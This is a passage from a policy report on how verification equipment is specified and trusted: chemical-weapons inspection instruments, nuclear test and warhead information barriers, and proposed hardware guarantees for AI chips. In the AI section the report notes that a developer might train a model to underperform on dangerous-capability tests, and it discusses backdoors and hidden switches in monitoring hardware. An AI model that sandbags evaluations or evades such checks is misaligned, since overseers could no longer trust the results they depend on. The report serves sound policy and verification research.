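An uncontested change takes about a year. A single objection sends the change to a vote but cannot block it, whereas under Open Skies one government could block a change indefinitely. The Conference also decides whether a disputed proposal is technical, a question the 1990 test ban protocol left open. The negotiators excluded some subjects from this procedure, including the core rules on confidentiality and the rules for challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice when it suspects cheating. In 2019, members used the procedure to add the Novichok nerve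 agents to the controlled chemicals.

### An instrument that can identify too much

The most revealing instrument on the list is the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, or GC-MS. An inspector injects a droplet of a sample, and the instrument vaporises it and carries the vapour through a long, thin heated tube. Compounds pass through at different speeds, so they come out one after another. A beam of electrons breaks the molecules of each compound into charged fragments, and a detector counts the fragments by mass. Software then compares the resulting pattern, which is distinctive to each compound, with a reference library.

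At a pesticide factory, a test for nerve agent ingredients would also show the factory's solvents, by-products and half-finished products, and a competitor could learn a good deal from these. Weaker hardware would not solve the problem, because the factory's own chemicals and the banned ones lie in the same range of masses. The 2010 specification therefore requires hardware that can detect fragments from 10 to 500 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one) and lists a wider range as "desirable". Software then limits what the instrument does at each inspection.

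The software can limit the range of masses, the sensitivity and the reference library. It can also display only whether relevant chemicals are present. The OPCW calls this "blinding", and its dual-mode software can run either blinded or open. Under the general requirements for inspection equipment, the instrument should also not record anything unrelated to the inspection.

Limiting what the instrument measures can make it more sensitive. In the OPCW's tests, which use the common pesticide malathion, the instrument must produce a clear signal from 50 billionths of a gram when it scans every mass. The requirement drops to 5 billionths when it measures only selected masses, because it then spends all its time on the relevant fragments. Both the inspected and the inspecting party could prefer the selective setting, at least when they know what they are looking for.

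Blinding costs more when the inspectors do not know. A library limited to listed chemicals has no fingerprint for a new agent, and a display limited to matches will not show an unexplained peak that an experienced chemist would have noticed. False matches are a problem for the other side. If a sample contains n harmless compounds, and each has a small independent chance p of resembling something in the library, then

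chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 compounds and a one in a thousand chance of a false indication for each, the chance of at least one false indication is 18 percent. This explains why the specification asks for "a minimum of false indications". If the screen shows only "present", the plant's managers cannot point to a poor fit in the data to show that the indication was false. They may have to choose between remaining under suspicion and letting the inspectors see the full data, so blinding protects a plant's secrets less reliably after a positive result than after a negative one.

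### What an inspected state has to trust

Under the specification, the Secretariat provides "independent" certification of the instrument's software for each kind of inspection. But the Secretariat is also the inspecting party, so a wary state would want to check for itself that the instrument keeps no record of its factory's products.

The specification requires the software to be in a form that the state can easily compare with a verified original. A match proves that nobody altered the copy, but the state still has to trust the original and the program that makes the comparison. Under the general requirements, the state must be able to verify the suppression when the inspectors arrive, so it can test the blinding directly with a mixture of listed and unlisted chemicals. If only the listed chemicals appear, the blinding works on the display, but the instrument could still be saving everything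 in the background.

For that reason the specification forbids any "hidden data storage hardware or software". It calls for dedicated processors to control the instrument and collect the data, with a separate portable computer and a detachable disk for the analysis. Data that survives when the power is off can stay at the site, in the joint custody of the state and the Secretariat. These measures are sensible because no one has to trust software when the disk is in a sealed box, but they work only if data can remain nowhere else. A modern instrument also has memory in its control boards, its sample injector and the computer's start-up chips, and checking some of these places does not show whether data remains in the others.

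The trusted base therefore extends well beyond the blinding program and includes the operating system, the reference library, every component with a memory and the people at the Secretariat who sign the certificates. The inspectors also worry that someone could hide a banned chemical by removing its fingerprint from the library. Surprisingly, the specification says it is only "advisable" to have measures that prevent and detect unauthorised changes to software or components.

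A device built to give only one answer would need less of this, since it would never hold the other data in retrievable form. The OPCW had a practical reason to use restricted commercial instruments. Its inspectors need to identify many chemicals at many kinds of site, and manufacturers already sold, repaired and improved the hardware.

### New models after thirty days

The Conference approves a specification, and the Secretariat then chooses a model that meets it. Before the inspectors use a new model, the Secretariat announces it to all members and invites them to examine it. The OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016) lists 36 such announcements between July 1998 and August 2015, many covering several products. The list of approved equipment gained six entries in roughly the same period.

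In March 1999 a new OPCW laptop became usable four days after its announcement. An invitation of July 2004 gave members 30 days, which became the usual period. The state has to ask for an examination, and the inspectors may use the item afterwards unless the state can show it was denied access. This arrangement is faster than the approval procedure in the 1990 test ban protocol, but it puts the work on the state.

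The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (August 2025) covers eight products, including a digital camera, binoculars, a thermal shirt and a bag available in sand or black. The Secretariat announced a laptop for the second time because its appearance had changed slightly. For every product, the column for approved changes to the specification reads "N/A". It also reads "N/A" in an OPCW invitation of April 2026, which announced a head lamp under the miner's lamp entry. The OPCW could now add a new product in a month to an entry that had taken over eleven years to approve.

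This division of labour keeps equipment current without reopening the list or tying it to one manufacturer's model. It has two weaknesses.

Most of the specifications set a minimum performance but no maximum. An instant camera must have at least 5 megapixels and a laptop at least 80 gigabytes of storage, so a camera with twenty times the resolution would fit the same entry. Open Skies, by contrast, set a maximum. The lack of a limit may not matter much for the OPCW's cameras, because the inspected state can control where inspectors point them. It would matter more for an instrument that records whatever reaches it.

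The other weakness is that a new model can add a function. By 2014 the Secretariat had announced a Samsung tablet and an iPad Mini under the entry for camcorders. The list prohibits programmable calculators, but a tablet can run any program its owner installs. The entry for night-vision scopes requires a device that uses starlight or other ambient light, but in 2014 the Secretariat placed a thermal camera under that entry. A thermal camera detects heat, so it can show which pipes and tanks are in use.

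The April 2026 invitation contains the clearest case. Under the entry for satellite positioning equipment, the Secretariat announced the Apple AirTag, a small tag for finding lost belongings, and listed it among items that "conform to" the 2010 specification. That specification requires a device that determines the location of the inspection site, is "incapable of emitting signals" and cannot connect with other equipment. An AirTag has no satellite receiver. It broadcasts a radio signal, and nearby Apple devices that detect the signal report the tag's position over the internet.

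The invitation does not give the tag's purpose, and the inspectors may only want to keep track of their luggage. Even so, the Secretariat had requested remote tracking, among other functions, in 1998, and that function never received its own entry. A product that provides it appeared under another heading 28 years later, with the same remark as a magnifying glass, "New item added to this line". An inspected state could exclude the tag on arrival because it plainly does not match the description, but this depends on an airport official comparing a consumer device with page 13 of a 2010 document.

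Examination can also miss a hidden flaw in equipment that matches its description. In August 2015 the Secretariat announced three encryption devices from the Swiss company Crypto AG, under the entry for secure telephones. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA had secretly owned Crypto AG until 2018, and that the company had sold rigged machines to many governments for decades. There is no public evidence that anyone rigged the OPCW's devices. But if governments used such machines for years without finding the flaw, an inspected state probably would not have found one with a month's notice.

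Specifications can also be based on existing products. The 2010 entry for the GC-MS gives a working temperature of 10 to 35 degrees Celsius, which according to a footnote is the range of the current Agilent model. The general section of the same document gives 5 to 30 degrees. The Secretariat had bought the machine before the Conference approved the requirement that described it.

### Inspections under the test ban treaty

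The protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists in advance the techniques that inspectors may use to find out whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion, and allows them in stages.

| Stage | Permitted techniques | Decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 days | Position finding, visual observation, photography and infrared imaging, radiation measurement, environmental samples, listening for aftershocks | At least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members approve the inspection |
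| Continuation | All of the above, plus active seismic surveys, magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical measurements | The inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it |
| Drilling for radioactive samples | Drilling | A majority of the Council approves it |

The early techniques include the urgent ones, since aftershocks die away and some radioactive gases decay within weeks. The later ones can map what lies underground, which a state may have good reason to hide at a military site. Inspectors who have completed the first stage go on to the second unless a majority votes to stop them, but drilling needs a majority in favour. The members agreed on the whole list at signature but made drilling, its most intrusive item, depend on a later vote.

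The protocol also limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres. On their first flight over it, inspectors may carry only field glasses, passive position-finding equipment, video cameras and hand-held still cameras. At sensitive places, the inspected state can restrict radiation measurements to showing whether the types and energies relevant to the inspection are present. This is the same idea as the OPCW's blinding and raises the same questions about software, because a good gamma-ray detector records the whole spectrum before anything can hide part of it.

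Adding a new technique would be very hard. The treaty has a simplified procedure for technical changes, much like the chemical convention's, but it does not apply to the part of the protocol on inspections. Changing that part takes a formal amendment, which any party can block by voting against it. The detailed equipment list is more flexible, since the protocol leaves it to the first session of the treaty's Conference and any party may propose items for it.

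That session has never taken place, because the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. Experts have prepared drafts in the meantime. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (2011) covers a meeting in Austria in May 2011, fifteen years after the treaty opened for signature, that dealt only with equipment for the first stage. In 2014 inspectors tested most of the permitted techniques in a large exercise in Jordan. The experts have been able to test and revise their drafts without a binding list, but no inspected state has yet had to decide whether to let the equipment in.

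## Warhead measurement devices that show only an agreed answer

A treaty can limit missiles by counting them, but one that required states to dismantle warheads would need a way to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. The plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a warhead give off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through container walls, so an inspector could in principle check from outside. START's neutron detector was used to confirm that objects were not nuclear, so an honest host lost nothing by showing the readings, but readings from a real warhead are secret.

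### What the radiation reveals

A gamma-ray detector counts the rays at each energy, producing a spectrum with peaks at energies characteristic of particular isotopes. Bukharin's *Russian and US technology development* quotes American weapons laboratory experts on how much an analyst could learn from one. The relative heights of the peaks give the mix of plutonium isotopes, which Russian law classifies. Combined with the detector's efficiency and its distance from the object, the peaks also give a minimum mass. Decay products show how long ago the plutonium was purified, and the signal between the peaks helps to estimate the thickness of the material around it.

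Inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons also pose a legal problem. Many people argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits giving them such data, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

Designers have tried two ways to get an answer without revealing the spectrum. The template method compares an object's radiation with a stored measurement of a reference warhead. American weapons plants already do this for their own accounting, and one of their systems can detect a change of about 4 percent in the amount of nuclear material. But the template is secret, somebody has to store it between inspections, and the inspectors need to know that the reference warhead was genuine. The attribute method checks a short list of properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium.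 It needs no secret reference, but the parties have to negotiate a threshold for each property without revealing the real value. Bukharin writes that American and Russian work shifted from templates to attributes around 1999.

### From the detector to the light

Both methods need an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, produced an unusually complete specification for one. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, explains that the United States and Russia wanted to place plutonium from weapons under the monitoring of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, while the material was still in a classified form. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*,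 describe how the device would work:

1. Operators place the sealed container in a shielded enclosure. A germanium detector records gamma rays, and a second instrument counts neutrons and notes which ones arrive together, because a splitting nucleus releases several at once.
2. One computer uses the gamma rays to work out the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Another analyses the neutrons, most of which come from plutonium-240.
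3. A third unit combines the results and compares them with the agreed thresholds.
4. A one-way link, the data barrier, passes the answers to a yes-or-no display.

The mass calculation shows why the device has to handle secrets at all. If m is the mass of plutonium-240 and r is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, then, ignoring the rarer isotopes,

total plutonium = m × (1 + r)/r

With 60 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the total is 1,060 grams. If the threshold is 500 grams, the inspector sees only "yes", but the machine briefly holds both secret numbers.

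The specification required those numbers to be kept in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The software was on chips that nobody could rewrite, and the computers had no hard drives. These designers tried to leave out permanent storage, whereas the chemical weapons inspectors' "blinding" software restricts an instrument that could store everything. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cut the power if anyone opened a door during a secret measurement.

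The machine also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from unclassified test samples. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was in use, so it should have behaved the same way in both. However, a machine could still be built to detect a warhead by some other sign, such as the shape of its container, and behave differently.

### Three properties, then six

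The Trilateral Initiative's experts agreed on three properties: the presence of plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and a mass above some threshold. They had still not set the mass threshold in late 2001. American specialists demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos National Laboratory in June 1999. Its components ranged from a desktop computer running standard IAEA software to a custom microcomputer running very little software.

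The next prototype measured six properties. On 16 August 2000 a Russian delegation watched it test the plutonium core of a real American weapon at Los Alamos, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*. Bukharin lists the thresholds:

| Property | Condition for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks stand clearly above background |
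| Isotopes | Less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Age | Last purified before 1 January 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | Less than 10 percent plutonium oxide |
| Symmetry | Each of eight groups of neutron detectors reads within 15 percent of their average |

The operators first measured two unclassified samples in open mode, a lopsided stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured the weapon core. The Russians chose the oxide for a repeat measurement in secure mode, to check that the answers stayed the same. Finally, the operators set off the watchdog to show that it shut the system down.

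Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, explains how the organisers chose the list of properties. Each property had to help separate weapon parts from other material, and the detectors had to be able to measure it in a reasonable time. The property's existence could not be secret, or nobody could negotiate about it, and the measurement had to reveal as little as possible.

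The organisers wanted to check for gallium, which weapon makers add to plutonium metal, but dropped it when the detectors could not find it reliably even in samples known to contain it. They also wanted to confirm that the plutonium was metal. No radiation measurement can show this directly, so they tested for the absence of oxide, which is a slightly different claim. They chose the isotope threshold of 0.1 partly because Russia treats the definition of its own weapons-grade plutonium as sensitive. That threshold is far enough from both American weapons plutonium and typical reactor plutonium (about 0.25) that a measurement error of 10 percent would rarely change the answer. A threshold closer to the real value would separate materials more finely but produce more wrong answers and reveal more about the weapon.

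### Who asked for more

The extra properties mainly reflected American aims. The United States was paying most of the cost of a plutonium storage building at Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, and wanted evidence that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) reported that Russian negotiators had accepted measurements showing that the material was weapons grade, but not measurements of its shape or of the other American criteria.

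Russia also planned to reshape the plutonium before it reached Mayak, saying that this would keep sensitive information from IAEA inspectors. The Americans asked to measure it before the reshaping. Russia refused, partly because the United States was not funding anything at the plant that would reshape it. American officials then intended to make the measurements a condition of any aid for preparing the plutonium.

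By July 2001 the list for Mayak was shorter. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, expected the main system there to check presence, isotopes, mass and absence of oxide, but not age or symmetry. They do not explain the omission, though a symmetry test would have meant little once Russia had reshaped the pieces. A simpler device would check every arriving container for only presence and isotopes, and the main system would measure a sample of them. That division seems sensible because the device in constant use would have the fewest functions.

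The United States later expanded its requirements again. According to *Concepts for the Measurements Subsystems of the Third Generation Attributes Measurement System* (2012), the US National Nuclear Security Administration asked its laboratories to add checks for highly enriched uranium and high explosives to those for plutonium. The new system would have to work on whole weapons as well as components. As of 2019, nobody had built a prototype.

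The number of properties grew unevenly in American projects, but Russia resisted and accepted only a few. No government enlarged a list after signing it, because none of these programmes produced a working inspection agreement. The requirement creep occurred during research and negotiation, before any treaty was in place to limit it.

Some of the pressure came from engineers trying to keep the machines running. Langner and colleagues report that both American prototypes developed intermittent faults in secure mode that did not appear in open mode. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, because in secure mode the machine could show only that something was wrong. They suggested a private display that would show error codes to the host alone. The display would have been useful, but it would also have added an output that only one side could read, and the inspectors would have had to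 check that the host could not use it to tamper.

The same experts discussed an electronic pulse generator for testing the machine without plutonium, simple probes for containers already in storage, and signal splitters that would let a plant also use the expensive detectors for its own accounting.

### The host's machine

A country that allows its warheads to be measured will probably want to supply the machine, or at least keep it afterwards. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), warned that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

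Geelhood and colleagues call the most worrying version a hidden switch. The machine gives correct answers until it receives a signal or meets a chosen condition, and then it passes a fake. Tests with known samples will not reveal the switch unless the testers happen to trigger it. Volkswagen used the same trick in cars, with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Geelhood and colleagues add that inspectors who cannot establish the machine's credibility might as well save their money and trust what the host says is in the container.

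Authentication and certification conflict in several ways. Inspectors would like to take the machine apart after it has measured a warhead, which is when the host most fears that it still holds secrets. They would like to test it on real warhead material, but the host can show them only unclassified samples that may be quite different. Raw data would help them find tampering, but the barrier has to hide it. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that no system had satisfied both sides at once in almost thirty years of research.

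Random selection deals with the first of these conflicts. Suppose the host delivers ten identical machines and has rigged one. The inspectors pick one for the measurement and take the other nine home. The rigged machine goes into use only one time in ten, and the nine at home have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secrets. If the host rigs three and the inspectors examine four, the chance of missing all three is

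(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) = 1/6

As with the duplicate CORRTEX sets of 1990, the odds apply only if the examiners can recognise a rigged machine. A weakness in the shared design, or in a chip that every machine contains, will be in all ten and may look normal in each.

Simple equipment is easier to authenticate. Geelhood and colleagues recommended circuit boards that an examiner can trace by eye, disabled spare ports, as little operating system as possible, and complete source code with its compiler. They warned that software without source code might save a little money at purchase but cost a great deal to reverse-engineer. An American system developed between 2005 and 2008 instead used commercial products, including a version of Windows XP. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, found that this made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

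### Britain and Norway build one together

If neither side trusts a machine designed by the other, the two can design one together. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began such a project in 2007. Each country built a prototype from the joint design, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010). A germanium detector sent its signal to a battery-powered electronic unit, which showed a green light if it found the declared radioactive material and a red light if it found none or too little. The unit then deleted the data.

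The first prototypes were built to detect cobalt-60, a substitute that reveals nothing about weapons. Both worked when the partners used them in a June 2009 exercise in Norway, where a British team played inspectors following the dismantling of an imaginary bomb. Before use, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could take the removed one away to examine. After use, they could examine everything except the data-processing module, which is probably where a cheat would most want to hide something. The exercise did not include authentication of the equipment the host supplied.

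The partners then moved on to plutonium, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). In autumn 2012 they measured samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They modified the device to improve its accuracy and tested the new analysis on standard plutonium samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which would be easier to authenticate.

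The finished device checked for the presence of plutonium and the ratio of its isotopes. Cobalt had been a stand-in for plutonium from the start, so the switch completed the original plan and was hardly requirement creep. The two governments called their device a research tool and warned that several factors would make it hard to use in real inspections. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) reports that Norwegian researchers have since tried the method on used reactor fuel.

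### An Apple IIe as a trusted computer

Kütt and Glaser wanted a processor simple enough for both sides to understand completely, so they chose the 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors.

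The processor's age was the other attraction, because a chip maker in the 1970s could hardly have planted a weakness aimed at an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined. A processor running at one megahertz also leaves little room for a hidden program.

Their prototype used an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s and an ordinary sodium iodide detector, with two circuit cards that they designed themselves. It followed the template method. The computer sorted 262,144 gamma rays into 256 energy channels, merged the channels into 12 broad bins, and compared the count in each bin (M) with the template (T):

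χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (M − T)²/T

If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the measurement has 10,300, that bin adds 9 to the score. Random variation alone adds about 1 per bin. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100 for the test and left negotiators to choose the one for actual inspections, which would have to allow for differences in the age and manufacture of genuine warheads.

The "genuine" object was a cobalt-60 source, and the "fake" was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. Each measurement took two to three minutes at a realistic counting rate. Over 150 measurements of each object, the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. The program took up about 4,000 bytes, plus less than 1,500 bytes for its working data, so an examiner could realistically read every instruction.

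The result is impressive for such an old machine, but the test was easy. The genuine object was the same source used to make the template, so the test could not show how much two warheads of one type might differ. The prototype could also save spectra to a floppy disk, which helped the researchers but would be unacceptable to a host. Its high-voltage supply was a modern commercial module, which the researchers proposed to replace with separate parts that an examiner could inspect.

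### Could a simple device miss a good fake?

A device that is easy to inspect may be too crude to catch a determined cheat. Kütt and Glaser reply that the detector crystal, not the processor, limits how sharp the peaks in the spectrum can be, so a faster computer would not improve them. When they measured the same sources with a modern system, they got essentially the same spectrum.

That resolves the worry about the processor but not the worry about the measurement. Highly enriched uranium is hard to recognise from its own radiation because the gamma rays from uranium-235 are weak. Bukharin describes an indirect clue, a more penetrating gamma ray from a contaminant in most American enriched uranium. The Apple device calibrates itself with the same gamma ray, emitted by thorium around its detector, which would probably make the clue harder to see. The attribute method has a similar gap. Göttsche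 and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, examine how well different techniques characterise an object when inspectors do not fully know its internal arrangement, as is normal with a warhead.

A newer device tests uranium by sending a beam of neutrons through the object and timing their flight. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and lower-energy neutrons arrive later, so the timing shows what the beam has passed through. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports that the device reliably told highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. The device hides the data with analog circuits instead of a digital processor. According to the paper, vintage computers make authentication easier, but both sides still have to check the stored program.

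Analog circuits avoid that check but require a beam and a more complicated measurement. The paper also suggests that a later version could run several amplifiers in parallel to examine more of the signal at once. This would make the fake harder to build and give the examiners more circuits to inspect.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies a software-testing technique to find tampering in the machines themselves. Testers feed many varied inputs to systems that should behave alike and look for differences in the output. This may trigger a hidden switch that a few standard samples would miss, though no finite set of inputs can cover every possible trigger.

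Even a perfect measurement device would leave other ways to cheat. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, the host would not tell the Norwegian inspectors how the warhead containers were built, and the inspectors could not judge whether someone might fool the detector from outside. Britain and Norway concluded that a verification system combines many elements, "each of which may be weak by itself". On that view, a simple device does not have to detect every fake if seals, cameras and records make it hard to bring one in. This is reasonable, but it moves part of the burden to equipment and procedures that the parties also have to negotiate.

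### Demonstrations without a treaty

No treaty has put an information barrier for warheads into routine use. After the Trilateral Initiative ended, specialists kept developing its design and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the plutonium inspections it was meant for never began.

The 2000 demonstration remains the strongest evidence that a host can accept such a measurement, because American security officials allowed a machine to test a real weapon part in front of Russian visitors. It is much weaker evidence that an inspector can believe the answer, because the Americans owned the weapon part, built the machine and controlled the room, which is the situation Glaser warned about. A later American project acknowledged in *Third Generation Attribute Measuring System* that nobody had "truly exercised" authentication before. Most of the other tests used cobalt, caesium or unclassified plutonium,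 and the two sides wanted each other to succeed.

Demand for such devices could grow. GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) reported that one American goal for a successor to New START, which expired in 2026, was to cover all nuclear weapons, including those in storage. Counting missiles would not be enough to verify such a treaty. GAO also estimated that devices measuring weapons' radiation signatures might need another 5 to 10 years of development, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023).

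## What AI verification proposals ask of hardware

Designers of warhead detectors at least knew what kind of object would be in the container. AI chips are harder to plan for because their owner may use them to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and no treaty yet specifies which of these uses would matter. Designers of verification hardware therefore have to guess at future rules, and they disagree about whether to build for one rule or for many.

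The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a report for ARIA, a British government research funder. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold an AI chip, its memory and a smaller computer called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If anyone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and, as an option, ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses how rival states might come to trust such a device.

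Baker and colleagues cover a wider range of methods, some of which need no new hardware. Governments and companies have also begun to act on the narrower problem of AI chip smuggling. The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which is meant to detect it, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in November 2026 that it would require some foreign customers to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence.

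### Nine functions and what each one gives away

| Function | Who proposes it | Rule it would serve | New information or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: a unique key or record for each chip | Aarne and Petrie; Nvidia | Every powerful chip is on a register | A list of who owns how many chips |
| Attestation | Baker and colleagues; Petrie and colleagues | Chips run only approved software | The exact software version, and so its known flaws |
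| Logging | Baker and colleagues | Declared training runs match what the chips did | Traces of models, data and code that a thief could copy |
| Timekeeping | Petrie and colleagues, through licences and update deadlines | Permissions end on an agreed date | When work took place; control of the clock could end a permission early |
| Location | Petrie and colleagues; Nvidia; the Chip Security Act | Chips stay out of banned countries and secret sites | Where data centres are, including military ones |
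| Limits on cluster size or total computation | Petrie and colleagues | No training run exceeds an agreed size | Control over how large a computer the owner can build |
| Workload checks | Baker and colleagues; Petrie and colleagues | Models pass agreed tests before wide release | Access to the model inside the checking device |
| Remote disabling | Petrie and colleagues, as an option | Chips without a valid licence stop | Power to shut down another state's chips |
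| Rule updates | Petrie and colleagues | Agreements that nobody has written yet | Power to change the other eight after inspection |

Few of these functions can stand alone. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number to sign with its secret key, as in attestation, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds,

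distance ≤ 100 × t kilometres

If a chip replies to a server within three milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometres away, allowing 100 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip. A cautious checker would allow 150 kilometres, since radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre. Someone faking the chip's location can add a delay to make it seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

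The check locates the key, so if someone copied the key onto a computer near the server, the chip could be anywhere. Verifying location therefore also requires an identity, signing code, an open network port and protection against tampering. Even with these, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That is usually enough to identify a country, but it could not reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

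Remote disabling can also enter the list of requirements without anyone explicitly asking for it. Petrie and colleagues kept the tamper response in a self-contained circuit so that nobody could trigger it from a distance. But they also describe licences that a chip would need for certain kinds of work, which restore much of the same power because the issuer can stop that work by not renewing them. The licences need a clock that the chip's owner cannot set back, which is why the table includes timekeeping even though it verifies nothing by itself.

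### The case for hardware that can change

Petrie and colleagues argue for flexible hardware because no one knows much about future rules. They call the risks they discuss speculative to various degrees, and they want a device that states can adjust as they learn which risks are real. States worried about losing control of AI might first freeze training above a certain amount of computation. Later they might prefer automated tests, with chips that stop training a model once it scores too high on some dangerous ability. If researchers then found that certain kinds of model were much safer, the chips could allow those and block the riskier kinds above a low limit.

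Fixed hardware could serve only the rule it was designed for, but AI chips stay in service for years and rules can change quickly. Petrie and colleagues expected demand for secure hardware to come partly from the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export policy announced in January 2025 that would have required strict security at some foreign data centres from 2026. The Trump administration scrapped the framework in May 2025. A chip with the framework's conditions built into its circuits would have become obsolete.

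Privacy is another argument for flexibility, and perhaps the strongest. A programmable processor can gather detailed records from thousands of chips and release one statement, such as that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without giving the actual amount. A simpler device that could only report each chip's count would reveal much more. Petrie and colleagues want the processor to act as the trusted third party that states cannot find among themselves, and would make the whole design open source so that every party could examine it.

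One proposal would require each guarantee processor to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, or block the AI chip from operating. The interval could change. Depending on the agreement, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set the rules. A treaty could also use the device only for verification, not enforcement.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is technically feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They also warn that a developer might train a model to score below its actual ability on the tests. A device could then accurately report a misleading score.

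### The case for a short, fixed list

Regular updates are also the best argument against flexible hardware. If a chip lasts five years and takes an update every three months, it will run about 20 firmware versions. The parties can examine the first as carefully as they like before they sign. They then have three months to examine each later version, and some may have functions that nobody had considered at signing. The 1990 test ban protocol allowed 45 days to approve a set of cables and recorders, whose function never changed.

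Security patches and new rules would arrive through the same channel. An owner who wanted the patch but objected to the rule could not simply decline, because the chip would stop working when the deadline passed. Under the CORRTEX protocol and Open Skies, equipment that both sides had already approved stayed available during such a dispute.

Aarne and Petrie address this problem directly. In their analysis of changeable rulesets, they consider requiring consensus among a group of approvers to prevent abuse, or alternatively a supermajority. They also discuss "rules about future rules" and a baseline ruleset that would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights. Petrie and colleagues add workloads that the device must always allow. Aarne and Petrie also consider extending the existing rules when approvers disagree. This may matter more than the voting threshold, because with a veto and a hard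 deadline, a single government could stop every chip covered by the agreement. An extension would keep the old rules in force while the governments argued.

These are good limits on who may change the rules, but they do less to ensure that anyone can examine a change in time. If the limits are written in firmware, a flaw in the update code could also let someone bypass them. A device that cannot accept new rules avoids both problems, but it keeps its original flaws and might become useless when the treaty changes.

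Aarne and Petrie point out that a designer can hide a weakness even in a published design, and they mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) did so in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Suspicion of DES fell partly on tables of numbers that the designers would not explain. For over a decade, outsiders who had the complete design could not tell whether the tables strengthened or weakened it. In the 1990s it emerged that the tables protected against an attack that academic researchers had not known about when the standard was published, although the short key, which the NSA had also influenced, was a real weakness. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the device together and justify every choice as they go.

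If the rivals cannot manage that, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors that follow the same specification, one from each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed. They estimate that this might raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Using two processors would stop either bloc from secretly approving forbidden work through a backdoor. But either bloc could shut the chips down by deliberately making its processor give a different output.

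They reject another arrangement, in which each bloc would build the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's computing. This objection depends on the processor's licensing function. A processor that only counted operations and signed the total could still report a false total or leak information, but it could not restrict computing by withholding a licence.

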